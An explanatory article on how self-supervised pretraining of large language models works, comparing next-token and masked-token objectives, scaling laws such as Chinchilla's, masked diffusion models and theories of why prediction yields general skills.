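# Self-supervised pretraining of large language models: how it produces general abilities and how those abilities are measured

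## What is self-supervised pretraining, and what did it replace?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and predicts text. This network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Self-supervised pretraining is the first stage of its training, in which the model processes a large body of raw text, usually predicting each next word from the words before it. The text provides the right answers, so nobody has to write them. From 2018 onward, this became the dominant method in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Until then, researchers mostly built a separate model for each task.

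### One task, one dataset, one model

Suppose researchers want a network to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. In the older practice, supervised learning, they first collect reviews and label each one with the right answer. They choose a network, set its weights at random, and adjust the weights until the outputs match the labels. They then test the network on labelled reviews kept out of training, and its score is the share it gets right. That score has a fairly definite meaning because the training and test reviews come from the same source and are used for the same task. If the researchers next want to sort questions by the kind of information requested, they start again with new labels, random weights and often a different network design.

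Labelled data was expensive to produce. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) used six standard datasets, which ranged from 5,500 to 650,000 labelled examples. Other tasks needed more elaborate labels. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) used more than 100,000 question-answer pairs from crowd workers, and about 550,000 sentence pairs for textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Few tasks had nearly that much labelled data. RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, has 2,490 examples.

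A network trained on a task with many labels can be reused on a task with few. Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016) tested this systematically in *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?* They trained a network on 550,000 examples of film-review sentiment, then used its weights as the starting point for two small datasets. On 8,500 examples of the same sentiment task, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.4%. On 4,800 questions to be sorted by type, such as whether they ask for a number or a place, it went from 90.8% to 90.4%. When they froze the transferred layers and trained only the output layer, accuracy on the question task fell to 55.6%. In a similar experiment with sentence pairs, transfer raised accuracy by about six points when the new task matched the old one, but transferring the hidden layers gave no gain when it did not.

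A likely reason is that labels contain little information. A sentiment label is one yes-or-no answer per review, and even half a million of them don't push a network to learn features that distinguish a number from a place. Word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing individual words, did carry over. Mou and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2008 experiment by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston that seemed to show transfer between labelled tasks, and found that most of the gain came from word embeddings. When the network started with embeddings pretrained on unlabelled text, the other labelled tasks added between 0.04 and 0.21 percentage points.

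### Text as its own answer key

Self-supervised learning gets its training targets from the data. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, distinguish it from supervised pretraining, which starts from somebody else's labelled task, and from older unsupervised methods, which mainly served to find good starting weights before supervised training. Take the sentence "The cat sat down". Hide everything after "The cat" and the target is "sat"; hide everything after "The cat sat" and the target is "down". Every position in every document yields a target in this way. (Some models, such as Google's BERT, instead predict hidden words from the text on both sides.)

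The units are tokens, which a tokenizer makes by splitting text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. Each token serves as a training target, so the collection has about forty thousand times as many targets as the large entailment dataset has labels, and no annotator had to write them.

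At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Training then needs a measure of how good the prediction was. The standard measure is cross-entropy: take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and compute minus its natural logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Here is the calculation for the four-token sentence, with made-up probabilities:

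| Token | Probability given to it | Minus the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| cat | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| sat | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| down | 0.20 | 1.609 |

The four costs add up to 9.210, and their average, 2.303, is the loss on this sentence. In general, for a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

The pretraining loss is this loss averaged over a large body of text. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. If a round of training raised the probability of "cat" from 0.02 to 0.04 and changed nothing else, the loss on the sentence would fall to 2.129.

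Perplexity expresses the loss $L$ on another scale, as $e^L$. In the example it is 10, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8. Loss and perplexity both depend on the tokenizer, since longer tokens are harder to predict, so comparing them between models with different vocabularies makes little sense. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text, rather than the number of tokens, avoids this problem.

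A small reduction in average loss can greatly increase the probability a model assigns to a long text. In its discussion of scaling, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that lowering the average loss by $\Delta L$ multiplies the probability of a whole text of $n$ words by $e^{n\Delta L}$. An improvement of 0.01 therefore makes a real thousand-word text about 22,000 times more probable.

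### Pretrain, then fine-tune

Neither language models nor the idea of reusing them was new in 2018. Howard and Ruder credit Andrew Dai and Quoc Le with first proposing, in 2015, to fine-tune a language model, meaning to continue training it on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Their method needed millions of documents from the target domain to work well. In 2018, three systems got much better results with general text.

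Of these methods, ELMo changed existing practice the least. Peters and colleagues trained one network to predict the next word and another to predict the previous word, on about 30 million sentences, and then froze the weights. For each new task, they kept the existing specialised model and gave it the frozen networks' internal representations as extra input. This improved on the previous best result in all six tasks they tried. On question answering, their baseline model's score rose from 81.1 to 85.8. But every task still had its own architecture, and researchers still trained most of it from scratch.

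ULMFiT, from Howard and Ruder, replaced the specialised models with a single network design trained in three stages: pretraining on 103 million words of Wikipedia, further language modelling on text from the target task, and finally training as a classifier on the labels. Fine-tuning on a small labelled set tended to erase what the network had learned from Wikipedia, so Howard and Ruder changed the lower layers more slowly than the upper ones and unfroze the layers one at a time from the top. On film reviews, ULMFiT with 100 labelled examples did as well as a model trained from scratch on 1,000. When it was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it did as well as a model trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled examples.

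GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, applied this recipe to the Transformer, a 2017 network design that handles long stretches of text better than earlier designs. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the 117-million-parameter model to predict the next token in over 7,000 unpublished books. They called this "unsupervised" pre-training, though "self-supervised" is now the usual word. The model reached a perplexity of 18.4 on that text, which is a loss of about 2.91. To fine-tune it for a task, they added one output layer and rewrote each example as a single sequence of tokens, so an entailment pair became the first sentence, a separator and the second sentence. Three passes over the labelled data were enough in most cases.

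The table compares GPT-1 with the best earlier result on each of its twelve tasks. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for grammaticality and the three similarity tasks, which use correlation or F1 scores, also out of 100.

| Task | Earlier best | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment: MultiNLI | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| Entailment: SNLI | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| Entailment: SciTail | 83.3 | 88.3 |
| Entailment: QNLI | 82.3 | 88.1 |
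| Entailment: RTE | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| Story endings: Story Cloze | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| School exam reading: RACE | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| Similarity: MRPC | 86.0 | 82.3 |
| Similarity: QQP | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| Similarity: STS-B | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Grammaticality: CoLA | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| Sentiment: SST-2 | 93.2 | 91.3 |

GPT-1 scored highest on nine of the twelve tasks, in several cases against ensembles, which combine the outputs of many models. This comparison cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of the Transformer, so Radford and colleagues also trained the same network directly on the labels, with no pretraining. Its average over eight of the tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Keeping the pretraining but replacing the Transformer with an older recurrent network lowered the average by only 5.6 points. Skipping pretraining hurt some tasks much more than others. The STS-B score dropped from 82.0 to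 30.9, while the RTE score dropped only from 56.0 to 53.8.

They also varied how many of the pretrained layers they carried over to a task, and each additional layer helped. Mou and colleagues had found almost the reverse two years earlier, when hidden layers trained on one set of labels were nearly useless for another. Even transfer between labelled tasks started to work once the model had been pretrained. Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, studied 33 tasks and found that training on one often helped with another, sometimes an unexpected one. For example, training a model to tag parts of speech made it better at answering reading-comprehension questions.

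GPT-1 still needed labels and a separate fine-tuned copy for each task, a requirement that GPT-2 and GPT-3 loosened. Developers now call a model that has had only pretraining a base model, and they call any later training post-training. Post-training includes fine-tuning on example answers to instructions and reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a small current model that its developers pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens before training it on instructions and with reinforcement learning.

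### Parameters, tokens and compute

Three quantities describe the size of a pretraining run: the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the training compute $C$, the total count of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). For a standard Transformer they are tied together by a simple estimate,

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Kaplan and colleagues derived the factor of six by counting the operations needed for each token. To process a token, the network uses each of its $N$ parameters in one multiplication and one addition, for $2N$ operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, or $4N$. The estimate leaves out some smaller operations, but Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) made a detailed count for models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and their totals were within about 10% of it.

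A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss or performance changes with model size, data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed power laws. When data is plentiful, the loss falls in proportion to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. When compute $C$ is allocated optimally, the loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.050}$. Ten times the compute then reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Although these gains are small, the result was useful because the trend held over many orders of magnitude and barely depended on the shape of the network, so a developer could train small models and predict the loss of a large one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of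 deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models whose slopes can differ from one regime to another.

How should a developer divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text? Kaplan and colleagues favoured size: with ten times the compute, make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models and disagreed. Parameters and tokens, they found, should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the discrepancy to the earlier runs, which were mostly of very small models and shared one learning-rate schedule whatever the length of training. One of their three methods was to fit

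$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}},$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$ and $B = 410.7$. Here $E$ estimates the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite data.

For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a size penalty of about 0.05, a data penalty of 0.25 and a total loss of 1.99. Gopher had too little training text, and more parameters could hardly help. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 for size and 0.16 for data, and its total loss is 1.94. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher. It also answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, compared with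 60.0% for Gopher, although the formula has no term for performance on exams or any other task.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. With $D = 20N$, compute is $120N^2$, so Gopher's reported budget of $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ operations gives a best size of 69 billion parameters. The ratio has held up better in later checks than the constants in the fitted formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula and got significantly different values for $E$ and for the data exponent, so the second decimal place in the Gopher calculation is not very reliable. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from the counts implied by the published network dimensions. They repeated the analysis with each version of the counts, and the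 best ratio stayed near 20 every time.

Developers now often depart from the rule on purpose, because it minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on far more text costs every later user less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-3 at roughly 1,900 training tokens per parameter. Training at this ratio is limited by the supply of text. The classical scaling laws assume that every training token is fresh, which is increasingly untrue of pretraining, according to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026). Developers have to use extra compute on repeated, paraphrased or model-generated text, which becomes less effective as scale increases.

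## How do next-token and masked-token prediction differ in what they produce?

GPT-1, Gopher and Chinchilla all learned by next-token prediction, also called causal or autoregressive language modelling. The main alternative, masked-token prediction, hides some tokens and trains the model to recover them from the visible text on both sides. Both objectives use cross-entropy to measure error. Next-token prediction produces a model that can generate text, while masked-token prediction produces one that is mainly useful for representing existing text, for example to classify or search it.

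### One sentence under each objective

The loss defined earlier for a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is the next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

For masked-token prediction, let $M$ be the set of hidden positions and $\tilde{t}$ the same text with blanks at those positions. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \ln p(t_i \mid \tilde{t}).$$

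The sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." has 11 tokens, counting the full stop. It comes from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model. The table shows what a model gets from this sentence under next-token prediction and under two kinds of masking, BERT's (also from Google) and T5's.

| Objective | What the model receives | What it predicts | Tokens that give a signal |
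|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | For each token, only the tokens before it | Thank, you, for, inviting, and so on to the full stop | 11 of 11 |
| Masked token (BERT) | Thank you for ___ me to your party ___ week. | inviting; last | 2 of 11 |
| Span corruption (T5) | Thank you (A) me to your party (B) week. | (A) for inviting (B) last | 3 of 11 |

A Transformer can't usefully be trained to predict every token from the full sentence, because attention, the operation that moves information between positions, would let it copy the answers. In each layer, the new vector at a position is a weighted average of information from other positions. If the position that has to predict "inviting" could draw on the whole sentence, it could copy "inviting" from the input, and the loss would fall without the model learning anything about language. A next-token model avoids this with a causal mask, which sets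 the weights on all later positions to zero. One pass through the network then gives 11 predictions, each made without access to the answer. A masked-token model removes the answer from the input instead. Every position can then use the whole visible sentence, but only the blanks provide a training signal.

Next-token and masked-token losses can't be compared directly. BERT's 110-million-parameter version had a perplexity of 3.99 on its hidden tokens, while GPT-1, which is about the same size, had 18.4 on its books. The texts and vocabularies differed, but BERT also had the easier problem because it could use the words on both sides of each gap. Multiplying next-token probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text, so a next-token model defines a distribution over texts that can be sampled one token at a time. Masked predictions made in a single pass don't combine this way,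 because the model predicts each blank without knowing what goes in the others.

### BERT and T5

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the token positions at random as targets. They put a blank in 80% of those positions and a random token in 10%, and left the original token in the other 10%. In their example, "my dog is hairy" usually becomes "my dog is ___", sometimes becomes "my dog is apple", and sometimes stays the same. They used this mixture because blanks never occur in the tasks that come later. Since some targets aren't blanked, the model has to build a useful vector at every position, not only at the blanks. Using blanks every time barely changed accuracy on an entailment task after fine-tuning (84.3, against 84.2 with the mixture), but it lowered the score for finding names in text from 94.9 to 94.0 when the pretrained weights stayed frozen.

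BERT's smaller version matched GPT-1 in size and averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, against 75.1 for GPT-1. But it had also trained on four times as many words, so for a fairer comparison Devlin and colleagues trained the same network on the same data with left-to-right prediction and with masked prediction. Both versions omitted BERT's second training task, judging whether one passage followed another. On SQuAD, where the model must mark the answer to a question in a passage, the left-to-right model scored 77.8 and the masked model 87.9. On a paraphrase task, the scores were 77.5 and 86.5. The masked model led by less than two points on the other three tasks. The largest loss would be expected on SQuAD, because a left-to-right model has to predict whether a word begins the answer before it has processed the words that follow.

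Classification with BERT uses an extra token at the front of the text. Attention lets that position collect information from the entire input, and a small added layer converts its final vector into scores for the possible labels. For retrieval, a common method is to average the token vectors to get one vector for the query and one for each document. A search system can store the document vectors and look for those closest to the query's.

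BERT is much less suited to writing than a next-token model. It gives one prediction per input position, so someone has to choose the number of blanks before knowing how long the answer is. A next-token model samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats until it produces a token that marks the end. Because it continues text, it can also take prompts. For example, the natural continuation of "translate English to German: That is good. target:" is "Das ist gut." Any task that people can write as the beginning of a text fits this format without a new output layer, though a model may not actually do the task. The drawback is that the vector for each word of the English sentence can reflect only the words to its left, even though the whole sentence is available.

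T5 combined next-token and masked-token prediction. Its encoder processes the input with attention in both directions, and its decoder writes the output from left to right. Its training objective, span corruption, replaces each run of hidden tokens with a single numbered marker, and the decoder writes out the missing runs in order. For example, hiding 15% of a 500-token text in 25 runs removes 75 tokens, an average of three per run. The input and output are both shorter than the original text, which speeds up training. Hiding 10%, 15% or 25% of tokens gave similar results, and runs averaging three tokens worked slightly better than choosing tokens independently.

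*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* compares the two objectives on the same encoder-decoder network. After fine-tuning on each task, the network averaged 71.36 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, when pretrained to fill gaps and 64.29 when pretrained to continue text. The paper concludes that filling gaps always gives better results on later tasks, but its own data include exceptions. With a decoder alone, the design that GPT models use, gap-filling scored 55.02 on SuperGLUE and next-token prediction scored 56.51. Much of the benefit of masking therefore seems to depend on a network that can use the text on both sides of a gap.

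### Which objective was better?

By 2022 the evidence from fine-tuning favoured masking, yet most of the largest models used next-token prediction. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) compared six combinations of architecture and objective at a larger scale, on tasks given only as prompts, without examples. They trained each model on 168 billion tokens. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, which made the compute per model roughly equal. The number of training targets still differed, because next-token prediction got a signal from every token and span corruption from about 18% of them.

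Straight after pretraining, the plain next-token decoder did best, averaging 44.2% on one collection of tasks, against 39.9% for an encoder-decoder trained to continue text and 32.9% for random guessing. On a second collection, every model was close to chance. The comparison excluded the masked models because a model that has only learned to fill gaps does not respond usefully to a prompt. The prompts in the first collection came from OpenAI, which had tuned them on GPT-3, also a next-token decoder.

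The ranking changed after multitask fine-tuning, in which all the models trained on a further 13 billion tokens of labelled tasks written out as prompts. The encoder-decoder pretrained with span corruption then performed best on both collections. Wang and colleagues also found that a decoder that had already learned next-token prediction reached a given loss on masked-token prediction 3.3 times faster than one starting from scratch. These results come from 2022 models. Despite the encoder-decoder's advantage after fine-tuning, developers of general-purpose models have mostly kept next-token decoders and applied post-training to them. One likely reason is that the same model can then do open-ended writing as well as short-answer tasks.

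Greater scale can overcome a failure that seemed to come from the training objective. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about money. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations of training compute, did no better than chance when given one example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, suggested that its left-to-right architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a bidirectional model of similar size. But Google's PaLM, which used the same kind of architecture and objective, later scored well above chance, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The improvement came between the version with 62 billion parameters, which had about as much training compute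 as GPT-3, and the version with 540 billion, which had about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

The suspicion was reasonable because, in a left-to-right model, the vector for "bank" in the first sentence cannot reflect the words after it. But later positions can draw on both sentences, so a model could learn to combine the information there. PaLM's result shows that next-token prediction does not make the task impossible, but it doesn't show whether a masked model would have needed less compute.

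### Using one after the other

The choice between the two objectives still matters for models that only need to represent text, because developers have begun converting large next-token models into encoders. These often outperform traditional encoders, but they were also larger and trained on more data. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) compared the objectives with model size and training data held constant. The study trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens in the standard setup, and ran over 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs. Every model used attention in both directions during fine-tuning, whichever objective it was pretrained with.

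Masking was generally better. Its lead was largest in question answering, as in BERT's experiment seven years earlier, and was also clear in classifying whole texts. In retrieval, the gap narrowed as the models grew. Next-token models did as well or better at labelling individual words, such as names of people and places. No single masking rate, including BERT's 15%, was best for every task. Higher rates worked better for retrieval and tended to help larger models too.

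Models trained with next-token prediction learned faster at first. At 610 million parameters, they led in classification and question answering for roughly the first 24 billion tokens, and in retrieval for twice as long, before models trained with masking caught up. With total compute fixed, spending the first quarter of training on next-token prediction and the rest on masking reliably beat masking alone. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also took one model of each kind, already trained on 100 billion tokens, and trained both further with masking. The one that had started with next-token prediction ended up ahead.

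Encoders can benefit from a period of next-token prediction even if they never perform that task again. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) investigated why in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, using encoders that they were adapting to biomedical text. One group of models continued with masking throughout, while the other switched to next-token prediction and then returned to masking for a short final phase. The detour raised average scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points in French and by 0.3 to 0.8 in English, where the original model had probably already trained on some biomedical text.

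Touchent and de la Clergerie compared the two groups layer by layer and found that the detour through next-token prediction had changed the lowest eight layers far more than a different random seed would, and that later masking did not undo the change. They then repeated the experiment with some layers frozen during the next-token phase. In the smaller French model, masking alone scored 58.9 and the full detour scored 61.6. Freezing the lowest eight layers reduced the score to 59.3, while freezing seven middle layers reduced it only to 61.2, so the benefit depends on changes in the low layers. They attribute those changes to the denser training signal, since next-token prediction uses every position. This explanation is plausible, but the freezing experiment shows only where the change has to happen. The detour changed both the number of targets and the direction of attention, and the experiment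 doesn't separate their effects.

Touchent and de la Clergerie's largest model had 350 million parameters, and switching objectives has not always worked. They cite a 2025 study by Orion Weller and colleagues, who trained matched encoders and decoders of up to 1 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. After another 50 billion tokens with the opposite objective, neither kind was as good as the other at the other's speciality. Those tokens added only 3% to the training, so the switch may have been too short or too late.

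### Writing by filling in blanks

Masked diffusion models turn masked-token prediction into a way of generating text. BERT always trained with about 15% of its targets selected. A masked diffusion model trains at every level, from almost nothing hidden to almost everything. For each text, the training procedure draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $u$, and computes

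$$L_{\text{diffusion}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{u}\sum_{i \in M} -\ln p(t_i \mid \tilde{t})\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random choices. On average $un$ of the $n$ tokens are blank, so dividing by $u$ gives lightly and heavily masked texts equal weight. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, and repeats with the remaining blanks until none are left.

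A masked diffusion model can fill several blanks per step, so it can be faster than a model that writes one token at a time. Reported speeds for open-weight masked diffusion models are about 2.5 times those of next-token models at similar accuracy. But the model predicts the tokens within a step independently of each other, so if two blanks could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", it may produce "New Angeles". Filling fewer blanks per step reduces these errors but is slower.

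The greater concern has been how much compute training takes. In 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues estimated that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times the compute of a next-token model to reach the same loss. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues reproduced that figure and reduced it to about 14 by dropping the factor $1/u$ during training. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each kind on 2.1 trillion tokens. The next-token model scored higher on all six multiple-choice benchmarks, but the margin varied widely. It scored 72.7% against 50.5% on easy science questions, and 36.2% against 34.7% on exam reading passages.

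Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that the comparison behind the 16x figure was unfair. The diffusion loss above is an upper bound on the text's negative log-probability. It scores the model as if it filled in tokens in a random order, but in use the model starts with the tokens it can predict most confidently. In their study of about 1,700 models, the old method gave a compute ratio of 17.8. When they scored the same trained models exactly, in the order the models use in practice, the ratio dropped to 12.8.

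The remaining gap in compute looks large partly because loss falls slowly as compute increases. At $10^{20}$ operations, the fitted curves give a loss of about 2.38 for next-token prediction and 2.78 for masked diffusion. That 17% difference in loss corresponds to nearly 13 times the compute.

Two design changes reduced the ratio further. The first, block diffusion, divides the text into short blocks, writes the blocks from left to right, and fills the blanks within each block in any order. The second uses one part of the network for the finished text and another for the blanks. The table gives the training compute of each design as a multiple of what a next-token model needs to reach the same loss.

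| Block size | Single network | Separate encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text (2,048 tokens) | 12.8 | not tested |
| 32 tokens | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 tokens | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 tokens | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 tokens | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Smaller blocks save compute by making prediction closer to left-to-right. In a block of four, a token can depend on at most three tokens to its right, and with a block size of one, the method would be next-token prediction. Wang and colleagues take the trend as evidence that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language. Small blocks also limit diffusion's ability to write many tokens at once, since a model with blocks of four can write at most four at a time. The largest compute budget used to fit the curves was about 3,000 times smaller than GPT-3's, and each model was trained with only one random seed. When Wang and colleagues tested two designs at three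 times the largest fitted budget, the differences in loss from next-token prediction were almost exactly what the curves predicted.

Loss also doesn't reliably predict which model will be more useful. Sahoo and colleagues tested another kind of diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks and can revise its choices later. It needed about 23 times as much compute as next-token prediction to reach the same loss. But after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, it solved 65.8% of the test problems, compared with 62.9% for the next-token model and 58.8% for masked diffusion.

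All these ratios assume that fresh text is plentiful. When it is scarce and a model has to train on the same text many times, masking may work better. Wang and colleagues cite two studies, by Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues and by Jinjie Ni and colleagues, which found that masked diffusion eventually overtakes next-token prediction under these conditions. This may be because each pass hides different tokens. There are 55 ways to hide two tokens in an 11-token sentence, whereas in next-token prediction the 11 prediction problems are the same on every pass. In 2019, T5's developers found that repeating a dataset 64 times barely affected their results with masking, but that 4,096 repetitions lowered the average GLUE score from 83.28 to 76.34. They did not run the same test with next-token prediction, so their results show that masking tolerates some repetition, but not whether it does so better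 than next-token prediction.

Gisserot-Boukhlef's group, however, recommends next-token prediction when data are scarce, because models trained this way learn more from the first several billion tokens. The two findings are compatible, since that experiment used each token only once. Models seem to learn more from a single pass through a text with next-token prediction, but to keep improving for longer over repeated passes with masking.

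## Why does predicting text produce abilities that nobody labelled?

Chinchilla learned only to predict text, yet it could answer two thirds of the exam questions in MMLU. The usual explanation is that the people who wrote the text drew on grammar, facts, arithmetic and their own purposes, so a model that captures some of these will predict their words better than one that doesn't. Most of the disagreement is about whether training leads models to capture these things or to learn simpler substitutes that work about as well on the training text.

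### The part of the loss that a model can remove

Text is partly unpredictable even for an ideal reader, because a writer could have continued in several ways. Let $q(t)$ be the true probability that the next token is $t$, given everything before it, and let $p(t)$ be the model's probability. The expected loss at that position splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_t q(t)\ln p(t) \;=\; -\sum_t q(t)\ln q(t) \;+\; \sum_t q(t)\ln\frac{q(t)}{p(t)}.$$

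The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. The second is the excess loss, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. Suppose writers follow "She poured the" with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. The entropy is then $\ln 2$, or 0.693. A model that gives each of these two words a probability of 0.25 has an expected loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.386, so half of its loss is excess.

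In the formula that Hoffmann's group fitted, the constant 1.69 estimates the entropy of text. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the total loss falls by only about 3%, but the excess over this estimate falls by about a fifth. The constant is an extrapolation, because nobody can measure the excess from text alone. Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that measuring it would require knowing how likely people were to choose each of the other possible words.

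To lower its excess loss on new text, a model has to capture some regularity that holds beyond its training text. For example, the number after "2534 + 7261 =" has almost no entropy, but a model that has learned only that a four-digit number follows must spread its probability over 9,000 candidates. It could memorise sums, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a method for adding takes far less capacity. Arora and Goyal use a 1971 example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two has an excess loss of $\ln 2$ on a question that people answer with certainty, and the same confusion will often cause errors in the sentences that follow. Similarly, a model that has captured a customer's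 aims can better predict the last paragraph of their letter of complaint.

Such gains barely change the average loss. Suppose one token in 1,000 needs a certain skill, and learning it cuts the loss on that token from 4 bits to 1. (Loss is in bits when the logarithm has base 2, and one bit is 0.693 of the units used so far.) The model's probability for the right token rises from 1/16 to 1/2, which is a large gain in ability. But the average loss falls by only 0.003 bits, about 0.1% of Chinchilla's total. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the average loss fell by more than twenty times that amount.

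### Many separate skills, one smooth curve

If a single skill hardly moves the average, a smooth loss curve could be the sum of many sudden improvements. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of scaling laws. They assume that prediction breaks down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given one or not. They also assume that models learn the most useful ones first, and that the frequency with which text calls for them follows a power law. Number the skills from the most used to the least used. The share of tokens that need skill $k$ is then

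$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the number that makes the shares add up to one. In the simplest case every token needs exactly one skill, and its loss is $b$ before the model learns that skill and $a$ afterwards. Once the model has learned the first $n$ skills, its average loss is

$$L_n = \sum_{k\le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k>n} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

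The last step replaces the sum over unlearned skills with an integral, $\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. The loss above the floor $a$ is therefore a power law in $n$, the number of learned skills.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with $N$ parameters learns a number of skills proportional to $N$, and the loss above the floor falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If data is the limit instead, and a model needs $\tau$ examples of a skill to learn it, the loss follows a different power law. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ that use skill $k$, so the last skill learned, skill $n$, satisfies $Dp_n = \tau$. This makes $n$ proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the loss above the floor falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

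The mechanism works on artificial data. Michaud and colleagues gave small networks 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each, the network received 100 random bits and had to classify the number of ones among three particular bits as odd or even. Loss on a single subtask stayed level and then dropped, while the average loss across all subtasks followed a power law.

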